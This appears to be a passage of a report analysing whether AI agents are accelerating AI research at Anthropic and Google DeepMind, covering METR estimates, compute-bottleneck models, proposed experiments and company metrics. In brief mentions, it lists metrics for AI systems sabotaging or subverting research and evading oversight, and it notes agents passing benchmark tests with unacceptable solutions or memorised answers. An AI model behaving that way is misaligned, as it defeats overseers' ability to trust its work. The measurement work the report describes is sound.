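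The answer depends on the choice of index and starting date. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that the rate of improvement about doubled once for each company's models, in 2024 for OpenAI's and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Coding agents were too weak to explain the 2024 speedup, which most people attribute to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same method later. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, so its judgement that AI caused most of the recent acceleration carries more weight than the graph alone. But nostalgebraist's objection is a good reason not to infer the cause of an acceleration from the slope of an index.

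Unreleased models further complicate the comparison. A company that includes them has more recent data, but may be counting early versions that differ little from models already on sale. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. If unreleased models are left out, changes in how long companies hold models back can look like changes in the pace of research.

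Google DeepMind had commercial reasons both to emphasize and to downplay how much AI was accelerating its research. Before the Gemini 4 releases, SemiAnalysis had written that the company was no longer a frontier lab, citing poor allocation of compute and departures from its reinforcement learning teams. That gave its new leader a good reason to talk about rapid self-improvement in a newspaper. In a safety report, a large acceleration would have raised awkward questions about whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

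OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-days in a later post about the work that AI can now do, where it also said that its researchers' use of agents could improve the products its customers depend on. In the autumn of 2025 it had publicly promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in the September report it announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements.

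## What evidence would tell the two apart

Randomised trials of AI tools have mostly measured individual developers. Company records cover the whole process of building a model but have no comparison group. The histories of cotton and chips show what happened after the first bottleneck moved, but only because they cover decades.

A decisive test would randomly assign labour and compute to whole research teams and run long enough for a second bottleneck to appear. Nobody has run one. The closest substitute is comparing companies, and the two clearest results conflict.

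### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Google DeepMind's index, meanwhile, rose in a straight line.

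The two indices may measure different things. Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, and Google DeepMind's mix could differ from both. Coding benchmarks can also exaggerate usefulness. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed a popular benchmark's tests. One check would be to score both companies' models on both indices. If Anthropic's doubling disappeared on Google DeepMind's index, the choice of benchmarks would explain most of the disagreement.

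The size of a speedup also depends on the baseline. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. That period includes months before the first reasoning models, when progress across the industry was slower.

A straight line is also weaker evidence of steady progress than it seems. Suppose a company's models gained 14 points on Epoch's index in one year, which is the industry's recent rate, and 28 points in the next. The best straight line through those two years would never be more than 3.5 points from the true path. The uncertainty range for a single model can be five points wide, so if the company had only a handful of models, this doubling of the rate could pass for a steady trend. Argon's above-trend score would fit the end of such a curve, though Google DeepMind attributes it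 to compute and organisation.

Individual scores with their margins of error would help settle this. Epoch AI did a similar analysis of AI progress in general, fitting several curves and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models seemed to be the cause. If reasoning models also explain Anthropic's doubling but took effect there later than at other companies, Anthropic's pace should settle near the industry's, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would push it higher.

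Anthropic's record also includes models it has not released. Both companies could date each model by when its training finished, which would remove the effect of changing release schedules.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic has automated more of its research than Google DeepMind. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, while Google DeepMind's agents made about 12% of code changes on their own. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If automation explains the gap in pace, Google DeepMind should speed up as its agents take over a similar share of the work. Within each company, the most automated teams should also have sped up the most, after adjusting for differences in compute.

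### Growth in experiment compute

METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the acceleration to compute used for research and development. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this additional compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

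Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple relative to their old trends, software progress triples. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast.

Even with an incentive to buy chips, Anthropic may not have been able to get enough of them. If it did, the extra compute could still be a result of AI, because the company might not have bought it if agents had not made it more useful. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure may therefore measure different things. Tadepalli's is the relevant one for predicting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

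It also affects how much a doubling can reveal about bottlenecks. Suppose experiment compute is $k$ times its old trend and AI multiplies labour by $U$. With equal weights, the CES function gives the speedup in software progress as

$$x = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}k^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}U^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

If software contributed half of earlier progress and training compute stays on trend, overall progress doubles when $x$ is 3. The table gives the lowest $\rho$ (the tightest bottleneck) that allows this.

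| Experiment compute, relative to old trend | Lowest $\rho$ with unlimited labour | Lowest $\rho$ with a labour uplift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| 3 | any value | any value |

If the labour uplift was 10 and experiment compute stayed on trend, an overall speedup of 2 rules out the value of −0.4 that sceptics took from manufacturing. If compute was 50% above trend, the same speedup is easily consistent with −0.4. If compute was three times the trend, the speedup is no evidence against even the tightest bottleneck. METR would not have been surprised by a smaller overall speedup of 1.3, which would allow values down to about −1.4 even with no extra compute. Knowing Anthropic's undisclosed experiment compute over the past two years would therefore narrow the range of models more than another round of benchmark scores.

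### Observations that separate the outcomes

The table lists something to track over time for each kind of evidence. It compares what we should see if automation overcomes complexity with what we should see if it moves the bottleneck.

| Observation | Complexity overcome | Bottleneck moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress as labour uplift grows | Keeps rising | Rises at first, then levels off |
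| Queue for experiment compute | May lengthen, then shrinks as experiments get more efficient | Lengthens with each better agent |
| Time from idea to tested result | Keeps falling | Hardly falls once coding is fast |
| Value of extra compute relative to an extra researcher | Rises roughly in step with labour uplift | Rises much faster than labour uplift |
| Share of research time spent checking AI's work | May rise, then falls as checking improves | Keeps rising while confirmed results level off |
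| Progress with compute held fixed | Stays well above the old pace and rises with better agents | Soon reaches a ceiling |

In the mixed case, the right-hand column would describe some periods and the left-hand column others.

A long queue for chips proves little by itself, since any company with faster researchers will want more experiments. How much the value of compute rises relative to labour is more informative. In the CES function with equal weights, one more unit of compute ($K$) is worth $(L/K)^{1-\rho}$ times as much as one more unit of labour ($L$). Multiplying labour by 10 on fixed compute makes compute 10 times as valuable relative to labour when $\rho$ is 0, about 25 times when it is −0.4 and 100 times when it is −1. A company could estimate this by letting its teams trade agent time for experiment time and recording the exchange rate.

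The price teams pay for extra chips would also help to identify a fizzle, in which progress levels off because good ideas are running out. Extra chips would then be worth little too. If progress levelled off while teams were paying more and more for chips, a shortage of compute would be the likelier cause.

### Three experiments

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much software innovation each can achieve. A company could also vary the number of agents, so that some teams get more agents, some more compute, some both and some neither. The teams' allocations must differ greatly, because luck could easily hide the effect of a smaller change. With equal weights and no extra compute, four times the labour doubles research effort when $\rho$ is 0 and raises it 1.6-fold when $\rho$ is −1. With 100 times the labour, the gains are 10-fold and 2-fold.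 A company might be able to run 100 times as many agents for one team, though it could not hire 100 times as many people.

Even a clear result would have limits, because teams copy each other's discoveries, and a team that gets by on old ideas for three months might not be able to for three years.

Another experiment would test whether results from small models hold for large ones. Researchers would take a random sample of training methods, including some that did badly in small tests, and use each one to train models of several sizes. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison by Gundlach's team between the transformer and the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A small test would still have picked the right design, but it would have badly underestimated the benefit. Methods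 that look useless in small runs and work only in large ones are a greater problem for automation, and nobody knows how common they are. If they are rare, agents could do most of their research with little compute. But Ho and Whitfill point out that running this experiment at full scale takes as much compute as a leading company's training run, so few organisations could do it.

The remaining experiment would test parallel work. Researchers could give the same research problem to groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and measure how long each group took to reach a set result. They would run the test twice, once with a fixed total of experiment compute and once with a fixed amount per agent. If larger groups were much faster only with a fixed amount per agent, compute would be the limit. If they were little faster either way, the cause would be coordination or steps that must happen in sequence,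 as in Trammell's model. The problem would have to be unsolved, because some agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had apparently memorised the answer.

### What companies could report

Most of these observations would also be available from ordinary records if companies kept and shared them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics:

- Five come from experiments: AI's performance on research tasks, its performance compared with people and mixed teams, whether oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance.
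- Two come from staff surveys, on productivity and on AI's part in high-stakes decisions.
- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.
- Four describe the organisation: the number and performance of researchers, the division of compute between activities, compute's share of research spending, and what AI systems may do without human approval.

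Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each can mislead. Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring software progress directly, but it could rise because of better data or larger training runs as well as automation. It also tracks the compute needed to reach an old level of performance, which may keep falling even if the best achievable performance stops improving. A drop in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but a rise wouldn't rule it out, because people become more valuable when the steps that AI can't do are the bottleneck.

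Of the 14 metrics, compute efficiency, researchers' time and the division of compute are probably the most useful for telling the two outcomes apart. Time records would show whether checking is replacing coding, though Chan and colleagues warn that the records can't measure mental effort and that staff may object to the tracking. The division of compute would show how much goes to running agents and how much is left for experiments. None of the metrics covers how long experiments wait for chips or how long an idea takes to become a tested result. Both should be easy to add, since cluster scheduling software can record when each job joined the queue and when it started.

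Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of it to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect secrets but hide the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is the most interesting thing to explain.

AISI published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026 partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track automation. The primer often reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention. If companies adopted that definition, readers could tell whether a claim like Kavukcuoglu's meant full automation or just useful tools.

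### Discoveries outside the companies

AI that speeds up research should also produce public evidence, so outsiders don't have to wait for company records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery in three fields since about January 2026.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. In the first half of 2026, the total number of vulnerabilities was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited was 10% higher. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw years after its disclosure, so this gap may narrow. For now, it resembles the gap between the growth in lines of code and the growth in software releases.

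METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated too, but found it hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main online archive roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers need not mean more discoveries, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers in the same archive did not seem to contain more results each. METR also counted solutions to problems on well-known lists and found that AI had helped to solve three in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considers this only weak evidence of an acceleration.

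Optimisation, METR's third field, is the closest to AI research. METR followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and found no clear acceleration in any of them up to August. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credited a language model with just one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

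METR found it puzzling that optimisation had not accelerated, since AI systems had done well on individual optimisation problems. It suggests four reasons for the differences between fields: people may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, some fields may suit AI better, companies may keep discoveries secret, and some records may be poor. Secrecy would explain how progress could accelerate inside Anthropic while the public record stayed flat, because a company gains little by publishing a cheaper way to train models. Outsiders could test the first explanation by spending heavily on AI for a problem where progress has been slow. If progress still didn't speed up, the problem itself would probably be the obstacle.

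### Forecasts and what would change them

Experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It gives AI speeding up AI research as an example of how the acceleration could happen.

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms.

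| | Specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters would disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change little, because many of the forecasters already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

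The pilot is only suggestive because it had just 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It also predates the evidence from 2026. The forecasters considered what would follow if AI first matched top researchers, but at Anthropic, progress seems to have accelerated while agents still did poorly in tests of open-ended research. Mastery of month-long projects may therefore not be necessary for a large speedup.

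Doubling the pace would still fall well short of the pilot's threshold, because two years would bring four years' worth of progress rather than six. To reach six, the pace would have to average three times the old one, for instance by rising steadily from double to quadruple over the two years. A one-time gain from better coding tools would be unlikely to explain such a rise.
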